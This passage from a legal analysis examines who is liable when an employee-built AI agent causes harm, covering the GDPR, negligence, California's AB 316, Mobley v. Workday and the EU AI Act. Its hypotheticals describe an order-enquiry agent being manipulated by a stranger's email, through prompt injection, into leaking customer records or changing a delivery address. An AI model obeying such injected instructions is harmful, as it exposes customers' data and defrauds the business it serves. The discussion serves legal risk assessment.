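The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the wholesaler if it is based in the EU or offers goods to people there. The regulation protects information about identifiable people. This includes a named buyer's email address, even if the buyer works for a business customer, but not that business's order total on its own.

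Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here the controller is the wholesaler, even if the sales manager made all the choices alone, because the manager was doing the company's work. Microsoft, which handles the data on the wholesaler's behalf, is normally a "processor". If it used the data for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use.

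Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to provide security that suits the risk, taking into account the available technology and its cost. In a December 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. It also held that the controller has to prove that its security was adequate.

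The wholesaler would struggle to prove this for the original order-enquiry agent. Answering an enquiry requires three values from one customer's record, but the manager's login gave the agent access to 480,000 records. The GDPR also requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, so a regulator could object to that access even if no attacker had used it.

#### The 72-hour deadline

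Suppose the IT administrator confirms at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that the agent has emailed 40 customers' records to a stranger. Under Article 33, the wholesaler has to notify the data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, by 10 a.m. on Friday. It doesn't have to notify the regulator if the leak is unlikely to put those customers at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the customers as well. If the platform vendor discovers the leak first, it has to inform the wholesaler without undue delay.

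The wholesaler has to report the leak even if some details are missing, because it can send them later. But it will have to estimate how many people the leak affected. If the logs show only that the manager's account opened customer records, as it does every day, the wholesaler may be unable to tell whether the agent leaked 40 records or 4,000.

#### Compensation and fines

People can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss. They can claim from a processor only if it broke its own GDPR duties or went against the controller's lawful instructions. A mistake in the platform's address filter, like the one behind SalesBleed, might meet that test, but a builder's decision to connect the whole CRM would not. If the vendor and the wholesaler are both responsible, a customer can recover the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can then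 claim a share from the other. A liability cap in the vendor's contract with the wholesaler does not bind the customer, who never agreed to it.

Regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 32 or 33. Fines must be proportionate, so a furniture wholesaler would normally pay far less than the maximum.

### Negligence and the unauthorised builder

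When harm involves no personal data or false promise, the victim may have a claim in contract or negligence. If a stranger's email makes the wholesaler's agent change a delivery address and a hotel's beds go to a thief, the hotel can claim under its contract. It doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, because it ordered beds and did not get them. Someone who has no contract with the wholesaler, such as a person who receives a fraudulent payment request from the wholesaler's address, would probably have to prove negligence.

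The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A court could compare the wholesaler's precautions for its agent with published advice, such as Microsoft's list of risky settings. That advice is not law, but ignoring it would be hard to defend. Even if the wholesaler was careless, a negligence claim by the victim of a fraudulent payment request could fail, because American and English courts often reject such claims for purely financial loss between parties with no special relationship.

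#### When the employee had no permission

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, defines an employee for this purpose by the employer's right to control how the work is done. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) stresses that an employer can have this right without using it. The wholesaler therefore can't avoid liability by pointing out that nobody supervised the sales manager.

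A company might argue that its policy forbade staff to build agents. This defence would probably fail if a manager built the agent to serve the company's customers. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who obstructed a rival's bus, although the company had expressly forbidden this, because he was still doing the company's business.

The result changes when an employee acts for private reasons. An employee of the British supermarket chain Morrisons published payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online because of a grudge. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable for the employee's wrongdoing. A sales manager who secretly built an agent to copy the customer list for a new business would be closer to this case than to the bus driver's.

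Even then, the company might be liable for its own carelessness. If the IT administrator knew that staff were connecting agents to the CRM and did nothing, the claim would be about the company's failure to act, and the manager's motive would matter much less. The manager could be personally liable too, but a claimant has little reason to sue an employee when the employer can pay.

### Can a company blame the AI?

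In California, AB 316 prevents a company from arguing that nobody was at fault because the agent chose its own steps. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI, and bars that defendant from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This would cover the platform vendor as a developer and the wholesaler as a user, whether or not the manager's set-up also counts as modifying the AI.

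According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill responds to a concern that defendants might escape liability when an AI system causes harm. Liability normally depends on what people did, and an AI system's decisions may not trace directly back to a human. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill.

Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, so a company is not automatically liable when its AI causes harm. The defendant can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The California Senate amended the bill to make clear that these arguments remain available.

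Under AB 316, a defendant cannot avoid liability by saying that the agent acted by itself, but can still argue about causation and another person's fault, including that a criminal manipulated the agent through prompt injection. The success of that argument may depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection publicly in 2023, and Microsoft and Salesforce have since patched several examples, so a vendor would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. A small wholesaler has a better case, at least until someone shows that it received a warning.

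The vendor and the wholesaler can also blame each other. The vendor would argue that the wholesaler connected the agent to its whole CRM, and the wholesaler would argue that the vendor's trigger could run only on the builder's login. No reported decision appears to have divided fault in this way.

### Claims against the platform vendor

#### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, even if nobody proves they were careless. It covers software, including software that customers use over the internet without installing. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still govern earlier products. Copilot Studio has been on sale for years and Microsoft updates it often, so an early case may depend on which version caused the harm and when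 Microsoft released it.

To help claimants prove their case, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer refuses. This could be valuable to someone who has no access to an agent's logs or the platform's code.

But the Directive would rarely apply to the kinds of harm business agents have caused in researchers' tests. Only individuals can claim, so the wholesaler could not recover its own losses from Microsoft under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. Financial loss or loss of privacy alone is not enough for a claim, so the 40 customers in the leak would have to rely on the GDPR.

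A claim is easier to imagine if a shop's agent gives a customer the wrong instructions for fixing a wardrobe to a wall and the wardrobe falls on someone. The injured person would have to decide whom to sue and show that the agent was defective. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A shop whose employee built the agent by choosing options from menus might fit that definition, but no court has yet decided whether this counts as developing software.

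#### Mobley v. Workday

An American case tests whether a software supplier can be liable as its customer's agent, in the legal sense of a person or company that acts on another's behalf. The alleged agent is the supplier, not its software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because the companies had handed it part of their hiring.

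In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the claim that it acted as an agent of employers proceed, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports. Lin reasoned that Workday's software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, a spreadsheet supplier would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40.

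In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), this decision is preliminary, and employers typically ask the court to reverse it after the two sides exchange evidence.

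Workday has also argued that the age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over screening methods that unintentionally disadvantage older people. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal this issue early.

In the most recent major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly ran its screening from California. Lin found that under this law Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring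 decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, within the next few years.

The distinction Lin drew suggests how courts might treat low-code platforms. If the sales manager used Copilot Studio to build a recruitment agent and wrote its criteria, Microsoft's position would be closer to the spreadsheet supplier's. A vendor that sold a finished agent that ranked candidates by its own method would be more like Workday. Chang, who favours holding such vendors liable, argues that a recommendation recruiters almost never overrule should count as a decision. If courts agree, a vendor could not avoid liability just by adding an approval step in which recruiters accept nearly every recommendation.

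None of this would help the customers whose records the order-enquiry agent leaked, because Mobley's theory depends on the wording of employment discrimination laws.

### A new purpose can bring new duties

Regulators enforce the EU AI Act with fines, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

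| Start date | Rules | What they mean for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including AI literacy | It has to support staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency | Customers should know that an AI system is answering them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Strict rules for an agent that screens job applicants |
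| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products | Probably nothing |

The literacy duty is the one most relevant to untrained builders, and the Omnibus weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The stated reason was the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. A wholesaler that let its sales manager build agents without any guidance might still breach the duty.

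The Act distinguishes between a "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses one for its work. Microsoft is the provider of Copilot Studio. But putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so the wholesaler might be both provider and deployer of the order-enquiry agent its employee assembled. A provider must design its system to let people know they are dealing with AI, so it would be prudent for the wholesaler to add a line to each reply saying that it comes from an AI agent.

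Answering order enquiries is not a high-risk use, but an employee can make the agent high-risk by giving it a new task. Annex III covers AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or monitors workers' performance. The sales manager could bring the agent under Annex III by connecting a copy to a recruitment mailbox and asking it to rank the applicants, or by asking the original agent which salesperson handles customers worst. The second change might require just one more sentence of instructions and no new connector.

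Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Mills (2026) also stresses this point in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The duties include managing risks, writing technical documentation and assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider normally has to provide information and technical access, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. The wholesaler could then have to give a regulator documents about software it did not write.

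Article 26 sets separate duties for deployers of high-risk systems, which would apply to the wholesaler if it bought a finished recruitment agent. The wholesaler would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months and assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would also have to tell applicants that it was using the system to help make decisions about them.

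There is an exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only files CVs by date might qualify, but an agent cannot qualify if it profiles applicants, for instance by predicting their performance from their histories.

The three questions used earlier to decide who reviews an agent concern what it can reach, read and do, so they would not reliably catch a change of purpose. The agent in the example about salespeople would stay in the same tier. A company in the EU should therefore also ask whether the agent assesses people, and ask again whenever someone rewrites its instructions.
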